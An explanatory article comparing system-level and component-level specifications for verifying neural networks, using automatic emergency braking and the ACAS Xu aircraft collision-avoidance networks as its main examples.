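# System-level and component-level specifications for neural networks

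## What do system-level and component-level specifications say?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers often use one as part of a larger machine. In a car that brakes by itself, a network's only job may be to decide whether a camera picture contains another vehicle or a pedestrian, while conventional software and mechanical parts do the rest. Anyone who wants assurance about such a car can specify what the car must do or what the network must do, and the two specifications look quite different.

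A specification is a precise, checkable statement of what a system or component must or must not do. A system-level specification, sometimes called an end-to-end specification, covers the behaviour of the whole system in its environment. For example, it may require a car to keep clear of obstacles. A component-level specification covers only the network's inputs and outputs. For example, it may require the network to return a certain label for pictures of a certain kind.

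### What a verifier takes in and returns

Formal verification means checking such statements by mathematical proof. *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018), describes a procedure with three inputs: the system S, a model E of the environment in which S operates, and a property Φ (the Greek letter phi) that S must satisfy in that environment. The verifier combines S with E and checks whether every possible behaviour of the combination satisfies Φ. If so, it returns "yes", ideally with a proof. If not, it returns a counterexample, which is a concrete behaviour that violates Φ.

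The verification result holds only for the environment that E describes. If E allows a pedestrian to step out two metres ahead of a car travelling at full speed, no braking system can meet the specification, and the counterexample will be correct but useless. If E contains no pedestrians, a proof gives little assurance that the car is safe in a city.

For many real systems, researchers cannot prove that the specification holds, because the physics is too complicated or some parts cannot be inspected. They instead use falsification, a search for a run of the system that violates the specification. The search ends when it finds a counterexample or uses up its computing budget, and failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the specification holds.

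### The braking car

Automatic emergency braking is the standard example in this literature. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describes it in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) as a set of sensors and sub-systems that detect an imminent crash and apply the brakes if the driver has not, or brake harder if the driver has braked too little.

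The research version comes from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). A camera at the front of the car takes pictures, and a neural network classifies each one as showing an obstacle or not. The controller, which is conventional software, combines that output with the speeds of the car and the obstacle and the distance between them. In one of the paper's simulated cars, radar measures the distance up to 30 metres, and beyond that the controller relies on the camera and network to detect obstacles. The controller calculates the time left before a collision and switches between four modes: safe, warning (the driver should brake), braking (the car brakes for the driver) and collision mitigation (a crash is unavoidable, so the car brakes fully to soften it). Engineers call this system a closed loop because braking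 slows the car, which changes the camera's next picture and, in turn, the network's next output.

To write down what this car must do, Seshia and colleagues use signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time:

G [ moving ⇒ dist(car, object) > Δ ]

G means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and Δ (delta) is a minimum safe distance that the engineers choose. The formula means that at every moment, if the car is moving, then its distance from any object around it is greater than Δ. Dreossi and colleagues set this distance at 5 metres in their opening example. In one of their experiments, they require only that the distance never fall to zero, meaning that the car hits nothing.

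STL also gives each run a score that measures how comfortably the run satisfied the formula or how badly it violated it. For the requirement "the distance always stays above 5 metres", the score is the smallest value of distance minus 5 during the run. A car whose closest approach is 12 metres scores 7, and a car whose closest approach is 3 metres scores −2. A falsification tool uses the score as a guide, changing the starting conditions bit by bit to try to push the score below zero.

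The formula's terms are speed and distance, which a bystander could check with a stopwatch and a measuring tape. It doesn't mention pictures, labels or a network, as *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems* (Seshia, 2021) points out about this example. An engineer could replace the network with a different one, or the camera with a radar, without changing the formula.

It is also incomplete, because a car that never moves satisfies it. A usable set of requirements must also rule out needless braking, and NHTSA's rule covers both. National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026) summarises the rule as requiring a car to avoid any collision with a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness. NHTSA adds a separate requirement against false activation. In the no-contact tests, the car as a whole passes or fails. On 24 November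 2026 the agency proposed to move the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. According to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), the agency cited tests in which current systems struggle at high speed and in low light. When a car fails in this way, someone still has to find out whether the camera, the network, the controller or the brakes caused the failure.

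### Specifications for the network alone

Write f for the network, x for its input and y = f(x) for its output. The general form of a component-level specification is then the one that programmers have long used for ordinary functions:

for all x, with y = f(x):  P(x) ⇒ Q(x, y)

Whenever the input meets condition P, the output must meet condition Q, which may also depend on the input. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft and the oldest benchmark in the field. Its network receives five measurements, including the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and returns one of five advisories. The engineers who designed the system wrote nine properties for it. The third requires that the network not return "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly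 ahead and moving towards the aircraft.

That works because each of the five inputs has a physical meaning. For a camera image, P would have to pick out exactly the pixel grids that show a pedestrian, and nobody knows how to write that condition down. This is the main reason some researchers prefer to start with the whole system.

Local pixel robustness gets round the difficulty by starting from one particular picture, x₀, whose correct label c somebody already knows:

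for all x:  ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = c

The double bars denote the distance between a picture x and the original x₀, and ε (epsilon) is a small number. Every picture within ε of the original must get the same label as the original. A colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million numbers, each between 0 and 255. If distance is the largest change to any one number, ε = 2 allows every number to rise or fall by up to 2, which the eye would hardly notice. When the output is a quantity rather than a label, Cordeiro and colleagues require the new output to stay within a small distance δ of the old one. Both requirements are special cases of "if P then Q", where P means "x is close to x₀".

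*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) calls local robustness the most widely studied property of networks. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for writing richer specifications, attributes this to local robustness being well defined even when the task is impractical or impossible to describe fully.

The scheme of S, E and Φ also fits this case. *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) takes the network as the system S, an adversary who alters its inputs as the environment E, and robustness as the property Φ. The two levels therefore share one method but apply it to different things. At the system level, S is the car and E is the road with everybody on it. At the component level, S is the network and E is a supply of slightly altered pictures, and the specification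 does not involve speed, distance or brakes.

Most tools for verifying networks work at the component level. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe the field's annual competition in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Each task consists of a network, a pair of conditions P and Q, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it reaches no answer, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The developers of CORA, an entrant from the Technical University of Munich, call this kind of task open-loop verification. CORA also handles closed-loop verification, in which the network controls a system over time, such as a car that must keep a safe distance.

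### Four places for a network

Whether the network and the system are different things at all depends on how engineers use the network. Seshia and colleagues distinguish four arrangements.

In the braking car, the network handles only perception. It outputs a label, and the controller, the vehicle and the road determine what effect that label has. The car's specification is about metres and seconds while the network's is about pixels and labels, so someone has to work out how the two are related.

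A network can also control an actuator directly from sensor data, as in an experimental self-driving car from the chip maker Nvidia, where a network turns camera images into steering commands. This is usually called end-to-end control, or end-to-end learning when the emphasis is on training. An end-to-end specification is a requirement on the whole system, however engineers have built it, and is unrelated to either term. In end-to-end control, the network replaces the controller, but the system still includes the vehicle and the road. When the network commands the wheel to turn by three degrees, the car's path also depends on the tyres, the road surface and other drivers. The component and the system therefore remain distinct, even though the network's outputs are now physical commands.

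System-level and component-level specifications coincide for a neural network that decides loan applications. The network takes in an application and outputs an approval or refusal, with no other machine involved, so the survey treats it as the whole system under design. The system is open-loop, meaning that its output does not affect later inputs. Modelling it this way is partly a choice. If a bank's refusals change who applies next year, the network is part of a larger system, which could also be given a specification.

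System-level and component-level specifications also coincide when a neural network replaces an ordinary program, such as one that sorts a list of numbers. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), give a specification that fully determines the correct output: for every input list, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input. Bollig also notes that sorting is not a typical machine learning task, because there is no hidden pattern to discover in data. The most complete specification is therefore for a task where few people need a network. If a programmer builds the sorting network into a larger piece of software, it becomes a component, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that networks rarely stand alone in practice.

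### One run or several

Specifications also differ in how much evidence is needed to show a violation. A run is one complete behaviour of a system, such as a single drive of the car from start to finish or, for a network without memory, a single input with its output. The braking requirement is a single-run property, which computer scientists usually call a trace property. An inspector can tell from a recording of one drive alone whether the car came too close to something while moving.

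A hyperproperty is a property that one can check only by comparing two or more runs. One example is the requirement that a loan network ignore gender. In Bollig's version, any two applications that agree on every non-sensitive feature must receive the same decision. To show a violation, an inspector needs both a refusal and the approval of an application that differs only in gender.

Robustness can be of either kind. Local pixel robustness is a single-run property, because the picture x₀ and its label stay fixed and each altered picture either gets that label or does not. If one drops the fixed picture and makes the same demand of all pairs of nearby inputs, the result is global robustness, a hyperproperty:

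for all x₁, x₂:  ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ β ⇒ f(x₁) ≈ f(x₂)

Here β (beta) has the same role as ε, and the wavy sign means "similar". If "similar" means "the same label" and x ranges over every possible input, the requirement is too strict, because any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary between labels, and two almost identical inputs can lie on either side of it. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a more lenient variant that allows such label changes only near the boundary.

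The standard language for writing network verification queries cannot express hyperproperties without special additions, as Cordeiro and colleagues point out. Researchers are still developing methods for verifying them, and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) uses global robustness as its test case. Seshia and colleagues are not very worried about the theory. Global robustness and monotonicity (raising a given input never lowers the output, all else equal) involve only two runs at a time, so a verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and treat the pair as one program. Some security policies for whole systems are also hyperproperties.

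Besides system-level specifications, the 2018 survey lists ten kinds of property, nearly all of which apply to the network itself. Some properties fall under several of these categories.

| Property | What it requires | Runs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Input-output robustness | Small changes to the input leave the output (nearly) unchanged | One for a fixed input, two in general |
| Input-output relation | Inputs that meet P give outputs that meet Q | One |
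| Semantic invariance | Changes that preserve meaning, such as shifting a car within the picture, leave the output unchanged | Two |
| Monotonicity | Raising a given input never lowers the output, all else equal | Two |
| Fairness | Sensitive attributes do not influence the decision | Two or more, often with probabilities |
| Distributional assumptions | Inputs in use come from the same distribution as the training data | Many |
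| Coverage | Tests exercise the network in prescribed ways | One or many |
| Temporal specification | A network with memory behaves correctly over a sequence of inputs | Usually one |
| Correctness of the learning algorithm | The training software computes what its designers intended | Usually one |
| Semantic robustness | Similar scenes, once turned into pictures, get similar outputs | Two |

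## Why start from the behaviour of the whole system?

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry made the best-known case for starting with the system in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked what engineers would need before they could prove anything about a machine with a learned component, and identified specification as one obstacle. Their example is a module in a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They left open what a specification for that module should contain, and even what language it should use. They proposed specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead.

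Put together from that paper and the group's work over the next two years, the argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can define a perceptual task, such as recognising a pedestrian, precisely enough for a proof.
2. Engineers can usually state precisely what the whole system must do.
3. A network's error matters only through its effect on the system.

The first two premises show only that a specification is easier to write for the whole system than for a component. Ease is a poor reason by itself, since engineers can also precisely specify irrelevant properties, such as the car's colour. The system is the right place to start because of the third premise. People want the car not to hit anyone, and a wrong label is bad only if it makes the car more likely to hit someone.

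### From "unnecessary" to "derived"

In 2016 the three researchers wrote that formally specifying a learned component "may be unnecessary", except that engineers who want to test the component need some description of correct behaviour. Even then, an approximate description, a "likely specification", could suffice. They suggested obtaining it by specification mining, in which an algorithm infers rules that recorded behaviour seems to follow. Such rules describe what the component usually does, whether or not that is correct, so they can help a tester notice odd behaviour but are a weak basis for a proof of safety.

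In *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, a talk on machines controlled by software, Seshia (2017) summed up this advice as "Go System Level". By the time of their 2018 survey, Seshia and colleagues had worked out how to derive constraints on a network's inputs from the car's requirement. The survey describes these constraints as guidance on where to look for counterexamples and explicitly says they are not a specification of the network.

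The 2022 version of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* drops that reservation. It recommends that engineers first specify the system, then derive constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, and use these as the network's specification.

The 2022 claim is weaker than the 2016 one and easier to defend. A single indispensable task that requires a component specification would refute the 2016 claim that such specifications are unnecessary. The 2022 advice is compatible with any number of such tasks, because it concerns only the order of work and where the component's requirements come from.

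Starting from the behaviour of the whole system means that somebody must be able to derive the network's requirements from the system's. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, found that earlier guidance skipped this step. One example it discusses starts from the requirement that the car stop at a crossing when a pedestrian is crossing, and arrives at the requirement that the network locate pedestrians to within 50 cm. The paper calls the example compelling but finds in it no general method for getting from the first requirement to the second. Without one, it is unclear why the limit should be 50 cm rather than 20 or 200. *Safe AI* (2022) proposes calculating the network's requirement by working backwards through the controller, but describes its ideas as initial.

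Engineers now commonly speak of derived requirements. According to *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026), every learned component has "system-derived requirements", even one that a team takes ready-trained from elsewhere. In the paper, information also flows from component tests back to the system's designers, who have to reconsider if the tests show that a requirement was unrealistic. If no camera can locate a pedestrian to within 50 cm at the distance where braking must begin, they might add a radar or lower the car's top speed.

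### Can nobody specify perception?

A hand-written program for spotting pedestrians would also lack a definition of "pedestrian", so the difficulty is not specific to neural networks. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) write requirements for vision systems, while accepting that engineers turn to machine learning for vision because they cannot write clear requirements for it.

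Their principle is that if a change to a picture does not affect a human's decision, it should not affect the network's either. They took photographs and altered them in eight ways, including frost, blur and changes of brightness. They scored the visible damage from 0 (harmless) towards 1, and used the answers of about 2,000 people to estimate how much damage humans tolerate when recognising cars. For frost, the limit was 0.84. The resulting requirement on a network f is:

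accuracy of f on frosted pictures with damage up to 0.84 ≥ accuracy of f on the original pictures

A related requirement, with a limit of 0.91, concerns whether the network keeps its earlier label, correct or not. A computer can check both requirements, and neither is stated in terms of a car's brakes or a road. Hu and colleagues applied the method to 13 image classifiers and found weaknesses that other methods had missed.

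So the premise is too strong if it means that nobody can write any checkable requirement for a vision network. But these requirements are comparisons, so a network that recognises half the cars in clear photographs can satisfy the frost requirement by recognising half of them through frost. The requirements also rely on human labels in place of a written definition of "car". And human tolerance is a questionable target for a braking system, which is partly meant to stop for pedestrians the driver has missed. The premise is still defensible if it means that nobody has a definition of the task complete enough that a network meeting it would count as correct.

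### Can engineers state what the system must do?

The braking requirement concerns the car's distance from any object, but if "pedestrian" is too vague for a proof, "object" seems to be too. For example, the requirement presumably counts a child's bicycle lying on its side as an object, but not a plastic bag drifting across the road.

The reply is that the tool that checks the requirement can get each object's position without processing an image. In a simulation, the program holds a list of everything in the scene with its position, and the tool reads the distance from that list. On a real road, a trusted sensor has to supply the positions. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry note that the requirement itself fixes a set of sensors that the car must use to check its own compliance. "Object" then means whatever the simulator's author put on the list, or whatever the trusted sensor registers. This definition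 is crude and may misclassify the bag. But a person can read the list and dispute it, which nobody can do with a condition on 1.8 million pixel values.

This reply defends the premise about systems but weakens the premise about perception. If the simulator holds the position of every pedestrian, engineers can use those positions to write a requirement for the network too. For example, the network must return "obstacle" whenever a pedestrian stands in view within 40 metres. The 50 cm requirement has the same form. Because the simulator supplies the true positions, engineers don't need a definition of "pedestrian" to write either requirement.

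The simulator cannot supply the numbers, such as whether the range should be 40 metres or 80, how much of a person a parked van may hide before "in view" stops applying, and whether the network may miss one picture in ten. These depend on the car's speed, brakes and controller. On this reading, perception is hard to specify in isolation mainly because nobody can tell how good it must be without looking at the system. This premise is more modest than the original one, and it leads directly to the 2022 advice.

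Stating the system's goal takes care even when the goal is only to keep a distance. The braking formula on Seshia's 2017 slides omits the condition that the car be moving, so a pedestrian who walks up to a parked car would make the car violate the formula. An engineer can fix that quickly, but lawful or considerate driving is harder to specify. The engineer would have to decide, for example, how long a considerate driver should wait behind a hesitant cyclist and when waiting becomes obstruction.

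In the review *Trustworthy AI*, Wing (2021) accepts the system-level view for cars but concludes that verification will be limited to properties that can be formalised. She warns that some desirable properties, such as transparency or ethical conduct, may never have a formal definition, and that fairness has many reasonable definitions, some of which contradict each other.

In 2016 the Berkeley researchers claimed only that specifying the system is easier "in many if not most cases", and the 2018 survey limited the claim to engineered systems. Wing also suggests that law, policy and social norms can provide a context in which a formal question has an answer. For instance, a traffic rule that set a minimum gap for overtaking a cyclist would define one part of considerate driving as a distance. For the parts that no rule defines, starting from the system has no advantage, because "considerate"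 is at least as hard to define as "pedestrian".

### Dependence on the environment model

A proof's dependence on its environment model is a further objection to starting from the system. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write that dependence as an implication:

(the model satisfies the guarantee) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system satisfies the guarantee)

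When an assumption fails, the proof is still mathematically valid but no longer supports any conclusion about the real car. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time assurance, published between 2014 and 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee. The papers often underspecified assumptions about sensing and perception, and rarely stated assumptions about neural networks explicitly. A system with a learned camera module depends most on these assumptions.

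Starting from the whole system requires more modelling. A test of local pixel robustness needs only one picture and a number ε, whereas a system-level check of a self-driving car needs a model of other drivers, pedestrians, weather and road. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry concede that in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables such a model should contain. Verification traditionally deals with this by letting the environment do anything that nobody has ruled out, but for a car this yields too many useless counterexamples.

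The researchers propose working out which assumptions about the environment the proof needs, and choosing assumptions that the car can monitor as it drives. If an assumption stops holding, the car can warn the driver that the guarantee no longer applies. Ideally, the researchers want the least demanding assumptions that suffice, but they accept stricter ones if sensors can check those more easily. As of 2016, they had managed this only in simple cases.

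Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, restate the system-first position in the language of requirements engineering, the discipline of working out what a system's users and other stakeholders need. They build on a relation from Zave and Jackson:

D, S ⊨ R

Here D is the set of assumptions about the world, S is the specification of the machine, and R is the requirement. The symbol ⊨ means that R holds whenever D and S hold. Bennaceur and colleagues tested a simulated car's braking, using an evolutionary search to vary the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing. The car failed to brake properly in scenes with children, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather.

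A failure of this sort shows that D, S and R do not fit together, but not which of them to change. Engineers can reword the requirement, narrow the assumptions, or improve the machine, for example with new training data. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a sign that the operating conditions were drawn too loosely, so failures in it do not count against the car. That is reasonable for fog, but the same step could excuse almost any failure, and a developer who alone decides what counts as normal conditions has an incentive to use it that way. The search also cannot find failures that involve features missing from the model. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that it is complete, and their reported experiments left out pets and running pedestrians, which their software can represent.

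The objection only partly favours specifying the network instead, because results about a network also rest on assumptions. Wing writes the verification of a learned model as D, M ⊨ P, where M is the model, P is the property, and D here describes the data, including data the model has not yet seen. She asks how anyone can trust a description of unseen data, and compares this to the problem of trusting an environment model. Leaving the road out of the analysis makes the assumptions fewer and easier to write down, but the result then does not cover collisions.

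### Do errors matter only through the system?

Seshia illustrated the third premise with two errors by an image classifier called Inception-v3. He judged that one of the misclassified pictures might be of no concern and that the other was a real hazard. An accuracy score counts the two errors equally, although they differ in what the car would do next. The braking experiments produced a way to find that difference.

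Others have designed networks on this principle. In *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022), a controller must keep a pendulum within 45 degrees of upright, using a network's estimates of the pendulum's angle and speed from noisy camera images. The controller succeeds whenever the estimates are perfect, but the noise and the network's limited size make some errors inevitable. The paper therefore aims to limit the errors that carry a high risk of letting the pendulum fall.

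*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) makes the slightly more cautious claim that safety is largely meaningful only in the context of a system. For example, only the aircraft as a whole can veer off a runway. But components have their own properties that affect safety, such as a sensor's accuracy, and engineers can measure these separately.

The premise holds only for a fixed system in a fixed environment, and manufacturers seldom keep either fixed for long. Whether an error is harmless depends on the rest of the system, so a judgement that it is harmless is no longer reliable once the system changes. In the simulated car whose radar measures distance up to 30 metres, the network may mislabel a nearby vehicle without consequence. If the manufacturer removes the radar to save money, the same error becomes dangerous even though the network is unchanged.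 An engineer who recorded only that the error "does not matter" would lack the information needed to notice this.

### The scaling problem

The most serious objection to the 2016 claim is how hard it is to check a whole system. A proof would have to cover the network, the controller, the vehicle's physics and the road together. The networks in the Berkeley group's braking studies have up to 60 million parameters. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues say they sought a method that works piece by piece because perception networks are large and the conditions around them change.

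Simulation avoids the proof but needs many runs. Suppose that n simulated drives, drawn at random from the environment model, all satisfy the requirement. Standard statistics then give a lower bound on the probability that the next drive will satisfy it too. With confidence c, the bound is:

p ≥ (1 − c)^(1/n)

A thousand test drives without a failure show, at 99.9% confidence, only that a drive has at least a 99.3% chance of success. Showing a 99.9999% chance, which still allows one failure in a million drives, takes about 6.9 million drives without a failure. Retraining the network invalidates the result, because the tests covered only the old system. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) stresses this problem, since developers often retrain learned components.

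The usual answer in engineering is to divide the work. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one shows that the controller and vehicle satisfy the system's requirement Φ as long as the network satisfies some condition A, and then shows separately that the network satisfies A:

(if the network satisfies A, the system satisfies Φ) and (the network satisfies A) ⇒ the system satisfies Φ

After a change to the network, only the check of A needs repeating. But A is a specification of the network alone, and the argument started from the premise that such a specification is hard or impossible to write. Checking the whole system at once takes too much computation, while checking it in parts seems to require a specification that nobody has. Seshia named this problem in the title of a November 2017 technical report, *Compositional Verification Without Compositional Specification for Learning-Based Systems*.

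Some researchers conclude that the main problem is the missing specifications. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) bases its method on this view. It argues that safety analysis is hard because learned modules lack specifications, and that software engineering at scale needs specifications for unit tests and modular design as well as for proofs. It proposes a perception contract, which is a set of allowed network outputs for each true state of the world.

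A only has to be strong enough for Φ to follow. It does not have to define a pedestrian or require the right label for every picture, so a network that mistakes distant lorries for buses may still satisfy it. Researchers can therefore look for A by starting from Φ and the controller. The least demanding condition that works is called the weakest assumption.

In the braking experiments, the Berkeley group at first derived only the situations in which the network's output could make a difference, not a full condition on the output. In a component specification of the form "if P then Q", this restricts P, the set of inputs that matter. Q is still "the label is correct", with the simulator supplying the correct label. This is why the 2018 survey called the constraints guidance for a search. An engineer can use them to search where an error could be dangerous, and may find one, but finding none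 doesn't prove that none exist. The 2022 version lets derived constraints serve as the specification, which goes beyond what these experiments achieved.

### A sub-system that engineers can specify

The October 2017 revision of *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* adds that the specification may cover "a precisely-specifiable sub-system" instead of the entire system. Engineers can therefore choose a sub-system that contains the network and is large enough for them to state its function in physical terms, but small enough for them to check with reasonable effort.

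Vin, Seshia and colleagues illustrate this with a braking car. Three sensors estimate the distance to the car in front. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy when there is no rain or snow. The third sensor is a learned camera system with no guarantee. A small program passes on the median of the three readings.

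Each part of the car has a contract, which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. The three sensors and the median program together must report the distance to the car in front to within a given error. The controller must brake fully when the reported distance falls below a danger threshold. The vehicle must lose a given amount of speed under full braking. From these contracts, Vin and colleagues derive the requirement that the whole car keep its distance from the car in front. Lean, a proof-checking program, verifies the difficult steps.

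None of the contracts refers to pixels, and under good conditions the camera needs no contract. Suppose that the radar and laser readings are both within 2 metres of the true distance. The median of the three readings always lies between these two, or equals one of them, so the reported distance is also within 2 metres of the truth, whatever the network outputs.

These good conditions made up 35% of the simulated situations, and Vin and colleagues spent all their simulation time on the other 65%. If tests show that the distance is accurate in at least 90% of those, it is accurate in at least 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.90 = 93.5% of all situations. The brakes may fall short 1% of the time, which lowers the figure for the car to 92.5%.

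In the actual study, eight hours of simulation with the divided analysis showed, with 99.8% confidence, that the car keeps its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%. Testing the whole car for the same time gave a lower bound of 91.55% at the same confidence, and the divided analysis exceeded that within 15 minutes. The gain was smaller in a second study, where a drone had to fly along a wall in wind. The divided analysis gave 99.81%, compared with 99.61% from testing the whole system.

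A bound below 95% is far too low for a braking system, and the comparison favours the divided analysis partly because that analysis can take the manufacturers' guarantees as given. Vin and colleagues also assume the braking performance, treat their pieces of evidence as independent, and leave the gap between simulation and reality to future work. A more important limitation for the argument about perception is that no neural network processes images in this study. The simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise. The study therefore shows how to build a proof around an unspecified network, but not how well a real one would do in the 65% of situations where its readings can decide the outcome.

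Vin and colleagues wrote the proofs for the car by hand, which took significant time. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code wrote those for the drone, a system of similar complexity, in a few minutes. Lean checks the proofs in both cases, so it would reject an incorrect proof from the tool. Choosing the contracts is a separate task, and Vin and colleagues list deriving them automatically from a system's top-level requirement as future work. The 2022 advice depends on that step.

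## Does a network that meets its own specification make the system safe?

Engineers verify a neural network to help show that the system containing it is safe. The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are a good test of whether this works, because researchers have analysed them both alone and together with the aircraft. The networks take physical measurements as inputs, so if meeting their component specifications does not make the system safe, the difficulty of specifying perception cannot be the reason.

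### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration has been developing to succeed TCAS, the system used on large commercial aircraft. ACAS Xu is the version for drones. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes within range, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories every second: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn changes it by 3 degrees per second.

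The designers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process rather than writing rules for choosing between the advisories. In this model, each advisory leads to various next positions with known probabilities, and the model penalizes both near collisions and unnecessary alerts. An algorithm then calculated a score for every advisory in every situation on a grid. These scores fill a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the table's size raised concerns about the limited memory of certified aircraft computers.

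Researchers therefore trained neural networks to imitate the table. An encounter has seven variables: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The researchers chose nine values for the time and trained a separate network for each combination of these with the five possible previous advisories, which made 45 networks. Each network takes the other five variables as input, has 300 artificial neurons in six layers, and returns a score for each advisory. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Together the networks take up less than 3 megabytes.

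These networks are prototypes trained on an early version of the table, so a flaw in them may not be present in later versions of ACAS Xu.

### The ten published properties

Katz and colleagues used the networks to demonstrate Reluplex, a tool that either proves an "if P then Q" statement about a network or finds a counterexample. They listed ten properties, although Cordeiro and colleagues count nine. Katz and colleagues started with maps that show the best advisory for each position of the intruder. Each advisory should fill its own region of the map, but a map drawn from sample points can miss a wrong advisory between those points. So they chose three kinds of properties: no unnecessary turns, no inconsistent advisories within a region, and no strong turns when the aircraft will stay separated in altitude for a long time.

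φ3, the property about an intruder dead ahead and approaching, applies when the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction, with the drone at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. In that case the network must advise a turn, so "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. Reluplex proved φ3 for all 42 networks on which Katz and colleagues tested it, in just under eight hours of computing. They left out three networks, for encounters in which the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have about a minute or more before they lose vertical separation.

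Other properties failed. φ2 requires that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower than the drone. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. Katz and colleagues report that this was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. φ8 covers certain encounters with a large vertical separation in which the last advisory was "weak left", and allows only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" next. The one network it applies to violated it. This confirmed a mismatch with the lookup table that simulations had already shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Reluplex timed out on φ7, and on φ1 for four of the 45 networks, but otherwise the remaining properties held.

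*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) also describes a way to generate properties of this kind in bulk. An algorithm groups nearby inputs that have the same correct advisory, and a verifier checks whether the network returns that advisory throughout the region around each group. Starting from about 2.7 million inputs, the paper proves 125 regions free of any wrong advisory and another 52 free of particular wrong ones.

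The original ten are still a standard test for verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) turns them into 186 tasks, each with a 116-second limit. Some of these tasks took days in earlier years.

### Why the ten properties do not add up to "no collision"

φ3 does little to rule out head-on collisions. In this literature, a near mid-air collision means that the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. At the speeds in φ3, aircraft flying head-on approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more. Even if they start 1,800 feet apart, they are within 500 feet of each other after about two-thirds of a second, before the network runs again. A strong turn moves the drone only about 12 feet sideways in that time.

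If the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn comes far too late. If they will not lose vertical separation for at least five seconds, they will have passed each other by then. A network that violated φ3 would be faulty, but satisfying φ3 does almost nothing to prevent a collision. φ5 applies even later. It requires a strong right turn when an intruder at the same altitude approaches from the left and is 250 to 400 feet away, a distance that already counts as a near collision.

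Julian and Kochenderfer, who both worked on Reluplex, later called the ten properties "only sanity checks" in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019). Better distances would not be enough to turn them into a guarantee, because the collision requirement is about a whole sequence of states:

s(t+1) = F(s(t), a(t))

Here s(t) is the position, heading and speed of both aircraft after t seconds, a(t) is the network's advisory in that state, and F describes how the aircraft move during the next second. The system is safe if no sequence that begins with the aircraft far apart reaches a near collision. Each of the ten properties restricts a(t) at a single moment, and none involves F. An advisory that looks dangerous may do no harm because a later one corrects it, and a long series of advisories that each look reasonable may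 still end in a collision.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove that the networks prevent collisions over their whole operating range. Their assumptions favour the system: sensors are perfect, the drone follows every advisory immediately and exactly, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the intruder flies in a straight line. They also measure the distance only once a second, so a brief close approach between measurements does not count. A proof under these assumptions would give limited assurance about real flights, but a collision would be strong evidence of a fault, because neither a late reaction nor a bad sensor reading could explain it.

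The method first changes the system slightly so that it rounds the exact positions, speeds and headings to values on a grid before a network runs. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so a computer can find out what the network does in a cell by running it once for each previous advisory. This doesn't require analysing the network's neurons, so the method works for a network of any size or design.

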